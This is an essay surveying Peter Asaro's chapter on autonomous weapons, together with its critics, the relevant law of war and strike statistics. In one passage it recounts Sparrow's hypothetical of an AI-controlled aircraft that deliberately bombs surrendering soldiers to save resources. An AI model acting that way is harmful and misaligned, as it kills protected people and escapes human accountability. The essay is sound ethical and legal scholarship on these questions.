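# Peter Asaro's "Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

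## The chapter, its author and the weapons it discusses

"Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" is a 2020 book chapter in which the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that weapons able to choose and attack targets should always stay under human control. His main reason is that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so a machine's decision to kill a person violates that person's dignity, no matter how accurate the machine is.

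The chapter is the seventh of seventeen essays in S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020). It appears on pages 212 to 236, in the part on the near future of AI. The volume grew partly out of a conference at New York University in October 2016, where Asaro spoke on the first afternoon under the title "Killer Robots and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons" (NYU, 2016). In his abstract, he asked mainly whether it is ethical to hand the decision to use lethal force to a system that is not under meaningful human control. He also planned to discuss who could be held responsible for a wrongful killing, and what a treaty, or the lack of one, would mean for machines that make lethal decisions outside war.

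Judging by Massaguer Gómez's 2021 Spanish review, *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the finished chapter raises two kinds of objection to autonomous weapons. Pages 215 to 223 deal with dangers such as attacks on civilians, unpredictable behaviour and hacking. By page 229 Asaro has reached the objection from dignity, which he thinks would remain even if engineers had removed all of those dangers. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer concerns about the dangers with evidence of reliability, but needs a moral argument to answer the objection from dignity.

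Reviewers mostly liked the volume but disagreed about whom it was for. J. A. Stever, in a review for the library magazine *CHOICE* reprinted on BookCurl's page for *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called it "a superior work" and recommended it to everyone from first-year students to general readers. Massaguer Gómez saw an anthology of specialised papers, many of them unconnected to the others, and would not recommend it as an introduction. In 2025, the philosopher John Symons was more critical of the part on the near future, which contains Asaro's chapter. In his review essay *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the book a "landmark" but considers its most serious weakness to be that this part has no paper on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability, several of which later became main topics of the field. Symons accurately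 summarises Asaro's argument in one clause, that "autonomous weapons should always remain under human control", but neither he nor Massaguer Gómez tests it.

### The author

Asaro is a philosopher of technology who has also done AI research on neural networks, language processing and robot vision. He is an associate professor of media studies at The New School, a university in New York, according to its notice *SMS Faculty Member Peter Asaro Publishes a Chapter*.

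He is also a campaigner. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) recounts founding the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in September 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. Their mission statement called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots. It proposed that the discussion include a ban on armed autonomous unmanned systems and the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". That principle is very nearly the thesis of the chapter, which came eleven years later. In February 2020, Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) introduced him as ICRAC's vice-chair and a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

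Asaro combines research and advocacy in his public work. Tucker Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016), written for a Future of Life Institute series about AI safety research grants, profiles his work on legal liability and ends with him proposing a prohibition on automating decisions to use lethal force. His advocacy is a reason to look harder at his factual forecasts and at which weapons he includes in the ban he wants, though it doesn't count against his arguments, which should be judged on their premises. In the Carnegie Council interview, for instance, he thought it safe to say that no country had yet really fielded an autonomous weapon, but he could say so only by excluding missile defences that had been in service for decades.

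### What makes a weapon autonomous

On page 213 the chapter takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has no connection with ICRAC. An autonomous weapon is a system that automates the "critical functions" of selecting a target and using force against it. Both functions have to be automated, so a weapon that steers itself to a target that a person has picked does not qualify.

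"Autonomous" here has its engineering sense, which does not imply free will or intelligence. Asaro explained in 2012 that engineers call a dishwasher automated because it repeats a fixed routine, and a self-driving car autonomous because it uses sensors to respond to an open and changing environment. Both still follow instructions. The definition by critical functions does not depend on this distinction because it does not specify how the machine chooses, so a simple trigger could meet it as well as a neural network could.

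Asaro's own 2012 definition was slightly different from the chapter's. It covered any system that can select targets and initiate potentially lethal force "without direct human supervision" and without a person taking a direct part in the decision. Supervision is therefore part of the test. One could argue that this definition excludes a gun that selects and fires by itself while an operator watches a screen, ready to override it, because somebody is supervising it directly. The chapter's definition includes that gun because the machine performs both critical functions whether or not anybody is watching. So does the US Department of Defense's directive, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes systems that an operator can override.

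Massaguer Gómez words the chapter's definition in yet another way, as a system that chooses targets and uses force without *meaningful human control*. The phrase means that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force, though exactly what it requires is disputed. If an autonomous weapon lacks meaningful human control by definition, nobody can ask whether one might be kept under such control. The definition by critical functions leaves that question open, so it is the better starting point for an argument about what people ought to permit.

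Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition by critical functions the "standard view" and count Asaro's 2012 article among its sources, along with the Red Cross, the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch. They contrast it with a "demanding" view, under which a weapon must be capable of much more to count as autonomous. In 2017, for example, the British defence ministry required that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". By that standard, it could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened that wording. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that states and international organisations build their definitions around different features, which makes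 it harder for them to agree on rules.

### Four cases

The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over several countries are not autonomous weapons under this definition, though they are what many people picture first. By Asaro's account in 2012, these aircraft could take off, land, follow a route and circle a location automatically, and some of their munitions guided themselves by laser or GPS. A person still performed the critical functions of deciding what to hit and when to fire. Asaro saw that little would have to change to make the same aircraft autonomous weapons, since they would need only software that picked the targets and released the missiles.

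Anti-missile guns raise the opposite problem. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without operator input during the engagement. It is an autonomous weapon by the chapter's definition. Asaro partly conceded this to Carnegie Council. He said that one can argue missile defences have these capacities, but that the campaign was not really trying to ban them because they are aimed primarily at missiles rather than at people, or at vehicles and buildings with people inside.

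That exemption is sensible, but it does not follow from the definition, which depends on how a weapon chooses its target and not on what the target is. So Asaro defines a wider class of weapons than he wants to prohibit, and a treaty would need a second criterion to separate out the weapons he would ban. That criterion would have unclear cases too, since guns of this type also engage military aircraft, which may have a crew. Lundgren and Wood go further, arguing that the standard view, read literally, includes landmines and even combat dogs. They would prefer a base definition to which each user adds whatever the purpose demands, such as the kind of target.

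An autonomous weapon also does not have to be a single object. In a footnote to the 2012 article, Asaro imagines a surveillance drone that sends its pictures to a computer, which may be almost anywhere in the world. The computer uses them to start and direct a strike by a guided weapon at a third location. None of the three would count as an autonomous weapon alone, but together they make one if no person intervenes between the picture and the strike. This is why he prefers the term "autonomous weapon system". It also means that an inspector could examine the missile and the drone closely and find nothing wrong, because the software that connects them makes them autonomous.

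If the computer in that chain only recommends a target and an officer decides whether to launch, the computer is what the military calls a decision-support system. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* puts Israel's Lavender in this category, as a system that helps to identify and rank targets but needs human authorisation. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons because it informs a decision to use violence but applies no force itself. Asaro does not object to machine assistance as such. He told Carnegie Council that a gun that refused to fire when pointed at a civilian would be quite acceptable, since a person would still have to judge that lethal force was necessary.

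This last boundary is the weakest of the four. The system stays on the permitted side of the definition whether an officer studies each recommendation for an hour or approves it after a glance. Asaro therefore needs the further idea of meaningful human control to explain what is wrong with the quick approval.

### The law that applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds anyone who uses a weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its rules come up often in the debate, and all are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

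Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. It comes with a duty of precaution. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the expected military advantage. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which sensors might get better at, but proportionality requires somebody to weigh lives against a military gain, and the two have no common unit. In 2012 Asaro wrote that the primary question about the legality of autonomous systems under existing law was whether they could satisfy these principles.

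The order of the two steps is a problem for a weapon that finds its own targets. Suppose an operator instructs it to search an area for a certain kind of enemy vehicle. The operator has chosen a category, and the machine will later choose a particular vehicle. Sari points out that "selecting a target" can refer to the machine's choice alone or to both choices together, and that participants in international talks have wavered between the two readings. In his view, verification concerns the particular thing the weapon is about to hit, so nobody can complete it at launch, when that thing is still unknown. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because the rule applies only to an attack on a military objective. The Red Cross, as Sari reads it, suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If Sari is right, some of the legal work remains after launch, and either a person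 must stay in contact with the weapon to do it or the machine must do it.

Article 36 of the same protocol applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". (A British campaign group named after this article helped to formulate the idea of meaningful human control, but the idea does not appear in the article itself.) Asaro doubted in 2012 that anyone could carry out the legal review properly for autonomous weapons, because their designers cannot foresee how they will act in complicated and ambiguous situations. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that kept learning in the field, and so might alter its own program, would almost certainly fail the testing that the law requires. For a weapon with fixed software, the result depends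 heavily on the setting. For example, a gun that fires at anything flying towards it may pass easily if it is on a warship on the open sea, but may not if it is beside a civilian airport.

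## Asaro's case that a person must make the decision to kill

Distinction and proportionality limit whom an attack may harm. Asaro also wants to limit who may decide to attack. His first argument is the objection from dignity. His second is that when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. He usually presents the two together, but they have different premises and different weak points.

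### The argument from dignity

Asaro gave a compact version of the argument in his interview with Carnegie Council. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Killing a person is permissible only in narrow circumstances. In war it is permissible because a human moral agent is defending himself or somebody else against a threat.
2. Somebody has to judge that those circumstances hold and that killing is necessary. Only a moral agent who understands the value of a human life, and what it means to take one, can make that judgement.
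3. Machines are not moral or legal agents, and they do not understand the value of a life.
4. Therefore people may not delegate the authority to kill to machines.

Asaro regards targeting a weapon and pulling the trigger as separate moral acts, and he wants neither to become fully autonomous, according to *Killer Machines and Sex Robots*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Asaro argues both that a machine without this understanding would misjudge when to kill and that the understanding is part of what makes the killing permissible. On his view, such a machine should not make the decision even if it would reach the right verdict every time. Similarly, a court that convicts a man without hearing him wrongs him even if he is guilty.

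Asaro's conclusion also doesn't follow without a further premise, because the person who launches the weapon is a moral agent who may well have judged that killing was necessary. Asaro therefore has to add that this judgement must be made about each use of force, and that a general decision to send the weapon out is not enough.

### The duty not to delegate

Asaro had already made that addition in 2012, when he presented the same conclusion as a legal duty. He argued that individuals and states must not let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". The duty would bind police forces, border guards and prison services as well as armies. He derived it from human rights and the law of war.

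The human rights in Asaro's case are the rights to life and to due process. Soldiers in war may lawfully kill each other at almost any time, so the right to life there is narrower. An article in Defense One (2015) explains it as a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. Asaro thinks that only human control, supervision and responsibility can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary. He understands due process as the right to question the rules, and how they apply to one's own circumstances, before human beings who can understand the question, so he would reject an automated judge however well it performed.

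This is the weaker half of the legal case, because a soldier shot by a human sniper gets no hearing either. Asaro can claim at most that the attacker's deliberation is the only process a target in war ever gets, and that an autonomous weapon removes it.

Asaro's argument from the law of war is better. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if his act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. A villager who fires on soldiers unlawfully attacking his family may directly harm an army, but he keeps his protection because he is defending himself and others. Someone has to work out what he is doing and why to recognize this. Proportionality requires even more interpretation, since Asaro doubts that the lives and military aims being weighed have fixed values. He concludes that the law imposes a duty to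 deliberate about the harm an attack would do to people, and that no calculation can fulfil this duty. Similarly, an officer may delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom the officer must then oversee, and a machine is not a responsible person.

The law's drafters took human judgement for granted because they had only human combatants in mind. It is less clear that the law *requires* human judgement, since a rule written for people does not automatically forbid a machine that could follow it. Asaro wants a new treaty to make the duty explicit. Still, the legal version of his argument gives him an answer to Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two critics of a ban, who complained that the moral objection rests on a principle that one simply accepts or does not. He can reply that courts and chains of command already depend on that principle.

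### Whether dignity can support a ban

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they compromise human dignity, but she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Her first worry is that the word has too many meanings. It can refer to Kant's idea of an unconditional worth that nobody can lose, to a social standing that humiliation can reduce, or to a set of basic rights. Critics of the weapons also disagree about how they violate dignity. Asaro focuses on what the decision-maker lacks, while Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, focuses on the target, who becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

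Her second worry is that other weapons violate dignity too, so the concept does little to distinguish autonomous weapons from them. She finds more convincing the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and lack the understanding needed to judge proportionality.

Asaro can answer the first worry fairly easily, because his four steps barely depend on the word "dignity". Without it, one can still object that no moral agent judged this killing to be necessary. Sharkey's preferred argument also has a weakness, since it would no longer apply if machines acquired the missing abilities. She sees no good reason to expect that they will, but a permanent ban based on her argument would depend on that prediction. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give campaigners the opposite advice in their subtitle, "Put Human Dignity First".

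The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, presses the second worry much harder. A programmer who sends out a machine to kill enemy combatants has made what Leveringhaus calls the macro-choice, to kill people of that category. The machine makes only the micro-choice of which combatants to kill. He thinks that micro-choices in war have always been arbitrary. A mortar shell fired towards enemy positions may kill anybody there or nobody, and the only explanation for a particular death may be that the man was a combatant in the wrong place. It is hard to see why being killed by the machine would violate his dignity if being killed by the mortar does not.

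Asaro might answer that the mortar operator at least knows the value of a human life. Leveringhaus responds with the example of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots at 15,000 feet bombed coordinates without seeing their targets. He doubts that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Either all such killing threatens dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or none of it does.

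The Kosovo example weakens Heyns's argument more than Asaro's, because nobody on the ground can appeal to the humanity of a pilot three miles up. Asaro's argument requires that a moral agent make the decision, and the pilot is one who could refuse, however little thought he gives it. Leveringhaus bases his own objection to autonomous weapons on this ability to refuse. Soldiers have often declined to fire even under orders, whereas a machine that has picked its target will attack it, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. He considers this a real loss but thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh it, so his objection would not support an absolute ban like Asaro's.

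The mortar is a harder case for Asaro. He can reply that the crew make a considered decision about a particular use of force, since they know where the shell is going, roughly who is there, and that they are firing now. An officer who releases a weapon to search a province for targets for a week knows none of this. But an officer who releases one for ten minutes over a known column of tanks knows about as much as the mortar crew. The reply therefore supports Asaro's objection to long, wide-ranging missions but leaves his objection to short, confined ones open to challenge.

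Kahn (2022) goes further in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, arguing that dignity can demand the use of these weapons. He quotes Asaro's 2012 conclusion as an "admirably clear" statement of the view he rejects. For Kahn, an action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. He holds that a machine meets this standard if it does what a responsible combatant would do, regardless of what goes on inside it.

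Kahn supports this with a series of cases. In one, an officer fighting a just war has to capture a place called Point Delta, and the only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians. Highly sophisticated autonomous weapons, which do not yet exist, would be much better at distinguishing civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use them. If taking Point Delta would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians, the officer *must* use them. He reaches the same verdict when a well-behaved company is available but the weapons would make the distinction even better.

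Kahn is willing to grant that killing people by machine expresses contempt for them, as if they were vermin to be cleared out of a derelict building by a robot. But he considers that insult less serious than the harm to civilians whom a less discriminating attack would kill. In his terms, only the harm to civilians violates *basic* dignity, the kind that protects a person's fundamental ability to lead a self-directed life.

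That ranking assumes much of what is in dispute. If Asaro's second step is right, the machine both insults the soldier and kills him without the judgement that would have made his death permissible, and no violation is more basic than an impermissible killing. Asaro could also reject the choice as Kahn sets it up, by giving the well-behaved company the machine's superior sensors and leaving the decisions to its members. But if the only options are the machine, a murderous company or letting the assaults on civilians go ahead, he must either allow an exception to his rule or accept a terrible result to keep it. Of the three critics, Kahn raises the hardest problem for Asaro.

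### Sparrow's middle position

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who co-founded ICRAC with Asaro, wants a ban on autonomous weapons. But in *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepts that machines might distinguish military from civilian objects more reliably than people do in submarine warfare, in air combat or against tanks in a confined area. Such weapons are therefore not inherently indiscriminate, and any objection to all of them must rest on other grounds.

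Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person. On Nagel's view, whatever one intentionally does to somebody must be aimed at him as a subject, who could recognise that it is aimed at him. A soldier can meet this condition while shooting at another soldier, because he is responding to what that man is doing. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon picks the target, this relationship between two persons seems to be missing, since in a sense nobody decides whether the man lives or dies.

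Sparrow then finds a flaw in the argument, which is at its strongest only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool, the person who sent it does the killing and does have a relationship with the enemy, though the sender cannot identify them. The charge of disrespect then depends on what people take such a killing to express, which is partly conventional. Similarly, whether burning a body honours or insults the dead varies from place to place, yet deliberately insulting the dead is wrong everywhere. Sparrow concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but that those foundations are strong enough to support a prohibition.

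This seems the most defensible version of the dignity argument, but it makes the wrong depend on conventions, which change. If armies used autonomous weapons for a generation, killing by machine might no longer express contempt. That would make timing important, which fits Asaro's wish in 2012 to establish the norm by treaty before the weapons spread. Dependence on convention fits less well with his claim that the wrong is built into the idea of justice.

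### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's question about who does the killing also matters to Asaro's other argument. If the machine is only a tool, its user would seem to be responsible for what it does.

The classic statement, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), is nine years older. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI acts deliberately, without any malfunction or confusion about its orders. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

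Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Without that, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did the killing and why, and nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. But the more a machine makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the people who designed it or sent it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

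His aircraft is far more sophisticated than an autonomous weapon needs to be. Sparrow says himself that simpler weapons, which merely steer themselves or pursue a target within limits, raise no new ethical question. Asaro's version covers more systems because it needs only unpredictability, and he has a reason why each candidate for blame might escape:

- **The operator** cannot foresee everything that a complex weapon will do over a wide area and a long period. Without that knowledge, Asaro told Carnegie Council, one cannot hold the operator responsible for certain war crimes. As Davey points out, a prosecutor has to prove intention.
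- **The commander** normally answers for subordinates whom he failed to supervise. Asaro argued in 2012 that an autonomous weapon may undermine this duty and so shield the commander from blame for what might otherwise have been a war crime.
- **The manufacturer** may have to answer to its customer, since an army can sue over a defective product. The victim of a wrongful attack, Asaro told Davey, has "no real legal recourse".
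- **The state** is responsible in a general way for deploying the weapon, but it can plausibly deny that it expected an atrocity, or blame a malfunction.

Asaro also says that as systems become more sophisticated and less predictable, commanders feel less responsible for what the systems do. This is plausible, but Davey reports it from a conference talk and cites no study. The claim is also only about how responsible commanders feel, and a commander may be entirely to blame without feeling responsible.

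Asaro contrasts autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. Designers build a car to be safe, whereas anyone who uses a weapon intends harm and so takes on a special burden to use it only in legitimate circumstances. Car makers also face liability. Davey gives the example of Volvo, which intended to accept full responsibility for accidental harm, and notes that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies towards safer products. Wars have no comparable system. The philosopher Aron Dombrovszki thinks that critics of autonomous weapons apply an unjustified double standard, because similar problems arise for other AI technologies. The comparison with car makers' liability can also count against Asaro's argument. If a law can make Volvo pay for a crash that nobody at Volvo foresaw, a treaty could make a state pay for a strike that none of its officers foresaw. That would compensate the victims, though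 it would not identify anyone as a wrongdoer.

### Replies to the responsibility argument

The most direct reply, from Leveringhaus, is that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon know it might misapply force, even if they cannot know in advance what it will do at a particular moment. They choose to impose that risk on everyone in the area, and the choice is theirs whether the circumstances make it reasonable or reckless. He adds that states can pay for harm they did not order. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without authorisation and shot civilians.

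Leveringhaus also questions whether killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. One tradition in the ethics of killing focuses on the agent's intentions, which ties permissibility closely to responsibility. Another focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat. If he has, killing him may be permissible even if nobody can be held responsible for doing it. This argument helps defend using the weapons against enemy combatants, but not the killing of civilians, who were never liable to attack.

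Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller respond to Sparrow's argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They treat an autonomous weapon as engineers treat a bridge, for which somebody sets a tolerated level of failure. The makers are to blame if the weapon fails more often than that because they built it badly, an officer is to blame for using it outside its specification, and the regulator is to blame if the tolerated level was too lax. Nobody is to blame for the rare failures that occur within a properly set level, just as nobody may be to blame when an extraordinary flood destroys a sound bridge. Simpson and Müller think the moral question in those cases is whether the risk was fairly distributed among the people who had to bear it.

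Sparrow's 2007 position makes this argument harder for him to reject. He allowed that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, and he condemned only weapons for which this is *typically* so. His objection would not cover a weapon with a known, low failure rate. The practical difficulty is that a bridge has a regulator, inspection records and a public that can complain, while the civilians endangered by an autonomous weapon usually live in another country and have no say in the level of risk. Asaro also noted in 2012 that there was no agreed measure of acceptable performance.

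These replies largely close the gap morally, because deploying a weapon recklessly is itself a wrong for which somebody is responsible. They may not close it in criminal law, where a prosecutor who must prove intention can fail to convict an officer who was only careless. That is a good reason to change the law on recklessness and compensation, but a much weaker reason to ban the weapons altogether.

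### If the machine never erred

Suppose engineers built an autonomous weapon that attacked only legitimate targets and never caused excessive harm. There would be no responsibility gap, because such a gap arises only when a killing is wrongful. Sparrow's broader demand that somebody also accept responsibility for enemy deaths would be easy to meet, because a commander could answer for a weapon that did nothing wrong.

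Only the dignity argument would still hold, because none of its four steps involves error. Asaro wrote in 2012 that even a process "measurably better than human performance" should need human review before it initiates lethal force. He would have to maintain that position even if the review were the most likely source of mistakes, and a person's wrong decision might kill a civilian whom the machine would not have killed.

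## The case that autonomous weapons would save lives, and Asaro's answer

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that soldiers make wrong decisions often enough to justify building autonomous weapons. He does not expect the weapons to be perfect. They would only have to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, which would mean fewer civilian deaths.

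### Why a machine might do better than a soldier

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office reported in 2006. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Mistreatment was about twice as common among those with high levels of anger.

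A robot does not get angry. It also has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from many sources faster. They also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report violations, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

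The survey shows a lot of room for improvement, but it contains no evidence about robots. Arkin admits that engineers would still have to translate the law into rules a machine can apply in real time and build perception systems that can tell combatants from noncombatants. He thought it too early to say whether they would succeed. His argument is strongest for crimes committed out of rage or fear, but civilians also die because of bad intelligence, and a machine acting on a false report would make the same mistake as a calm officer.

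In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen extends the argument. Because no one dies when a robot is lost, an army could require more certainty before it fires, or have it use non-lethal force where soldiers could not do so safely. He mentions John Canning's idea of a machine that targets weapons instead of people, so that a civilian who carries a gun for protection would lose only the gun. Riesen accepts that the argument about non-lethal force applies equally to remotely piloted machines. The benefit comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, and a remotely piloted machine does that while a person still makes the decision to use force.

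The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, criticises the human decision itself, and names Asaro among his opponents. Given a choice between a bad person who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would not, he says, we would pick the robot. What matters to him is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He describes several situations in which a last human check would make things worse:

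- A commander may understand the situation better when launching a weapon than later, in the confusion of battle.
- A radio link that lets the commander recall the weapon may also let an enemy take it over.
- A weapon that has to wait for approval of each shot may be too slow to stop an attack.
- Somebody who has to kill a few people to save many may be traumatised by it, or become more willing to do evil later.

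MacIntosh thinks that one should sometimes reconsider. He objects to landmines, for example, when armies lay them with no plan for deactivating them after the war. But he assumes that whoever launches the weapon has morally acceptable goals and has weighed its likely effects. On that assumption, his cases show that a strict rule of human approval would sometimes lead to more deaths. They don't show how often this would happen, or what happens when the user has worse goals.

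The official version of the case is a working paper by the United States, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons. It lists five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

1. Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves when they no longer serve their purpose.
2. Software could search surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians.
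3. Better models could predict the effects of a strike.
4. Weapons could identify, select and attack targets automatically, and so more accurately.
5. Robots could scout ahead of troops, and automatic guns could stop incoming shells, so that soldiers would have less need to fire back immediately.

The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people chose that target. In a 2015 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, the American participant objected that the issue with autonomous weapons is the choice of target, not the precision. Two of the five benefits come from software that only informs a commander. A more relevant example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions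 with sensors to find and attack armoured vehicles. Asaro would accept much of the remaining technology, as long as a person still decided on each attack.

### Deaths per strike and deaths per war

When Carnegie Council put the American argument to Asaro, he granted that engineers might plausibly build software that avoids civilians better than people do. But he objected that accuracy per strike is the wrong measure, because an army that can hit each target more cheaply will hit more of them. As an example, he said that when the US military switched to guided bombs, its cost per target fell about tenfold and its target lists grew about tenfold.

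Total civilian deaths are the number of targets multiplied by the average civilian deaths per target. Suppose an air force using unguided bombs attacks one target and kills 20 civilians. With guided bombs, it kills only 3 civilians per target but attacks ten targets, so 30 civilians die. The total rises by half even though deaths per target fall by 85 per cent.

Total civilian deaths fall only if deaths per target shrink by a larger factor than the number of targets grows. In this example, deaths per target drop from 20 to 3, a factor of about 6.7. The air force could therefore attack six targets and kill 18 civilians, fewer than before, but attacking seven would kill 21. If the number of targets grew tenfold, each strike would have to kill fewer than 2 civilians on average for the total to fall.

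This calculation leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. Thirty deaths might be the better outcome if those strikes ended the war sooner or replaced street fighting that would have killed more people. Asaro's example also isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since people chose the targets for the guided bombs. So it is an argument for limiting the number of attacks, and it supports human control only to the extent that having people decide slows an army down.

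Asaro's historical figures are difficult to confirm. Guided bombs clearly need fewer attempts per target. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander Admiral Brad Cooper reported over 2,000 targets struck with 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours, according to FlightGlobal. That is about one munition per target, though it doesn't give the change in cost. For the number of targets, there is an independent comparison in Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, drew on the militaries' own announcements:

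| Campaign | Targets hit | Average per day | Civilians killed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 | over 6,000 in the first month |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | at least 271 |
| Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | over 1,000 | just under 20 | at least 258 |
| Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 | over 200 |
| Iran, first 100 hours, 2026 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 | over 1,100 |

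The deaths are Airwars' counts, except for the last, which comes from the Iranian documentation group HRANA.

Target numbers have grown in some wars. The United States opened the 1991 Gulf War with strikes on 150 targets, far fewer than were hit in the first days of the war in Iran in 2026. But the American-led coalition against Islamic State, which also had guided bombs, hit just over 3,000 targets in its first six months, or about 17 a day. These figures don't confirm a tenfold increase. Guided bombs make a long target list possible, but commanders and governments still choose how long to make it.

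The table does support Asaro's view that the number of targets matters. Civilian deaths per hundred targets range from about 17 in Lebanon to roughly 50 in Gaza, a threefold difference, while the totals differ about thirtyfold. But Airwars warns against predicting deaths from target counts, because population density, rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence also matter. The figures also can't show how many people would have died if the same armies had used less accurate weapons.

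### The wider dangers

Asaro would still oppose autonomous weapons even if total deaths fell, partly because many of the dangers he lists do not depend on how accurate each strike is.

One objection is that autonomous weapons would remove the soldier's ability to refuse an order, a loss Leveringhaus also regrets. Asaro's example is the Arab Spring. By his account, the military refused an order to attack the public in Tahrir Square and the regime fell. He warns on page 215 of the chapter, quoted in the student essay *Moral and Ethical Concern of Autonomous Weapons* (2024), that tyrants might turn autonomous weapons on their own people or use them for genocide. Terrorists might also use them against civilians, since people could easily alter a weapon meant to avoid civilians so that it seeks them out.

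In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, Monika Chansoria replied to this kind of concern that civilians also need protection from armed groups that hide among them, and that sophisticated autonomous weapons might one day provide it. But a government that can pick out insurgents in a crowd can probably pick out dissidents too. Paulo Santos, another participant, had signed an open letter calling for a ban but doubted that one could work, because a robotics laboratory could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks. His objection is stronger for terrorists than for tyrants, because a ruler would need large numbers of reliable machines to suppress a country, and the factories that make them are harder to hide than a laboratory.

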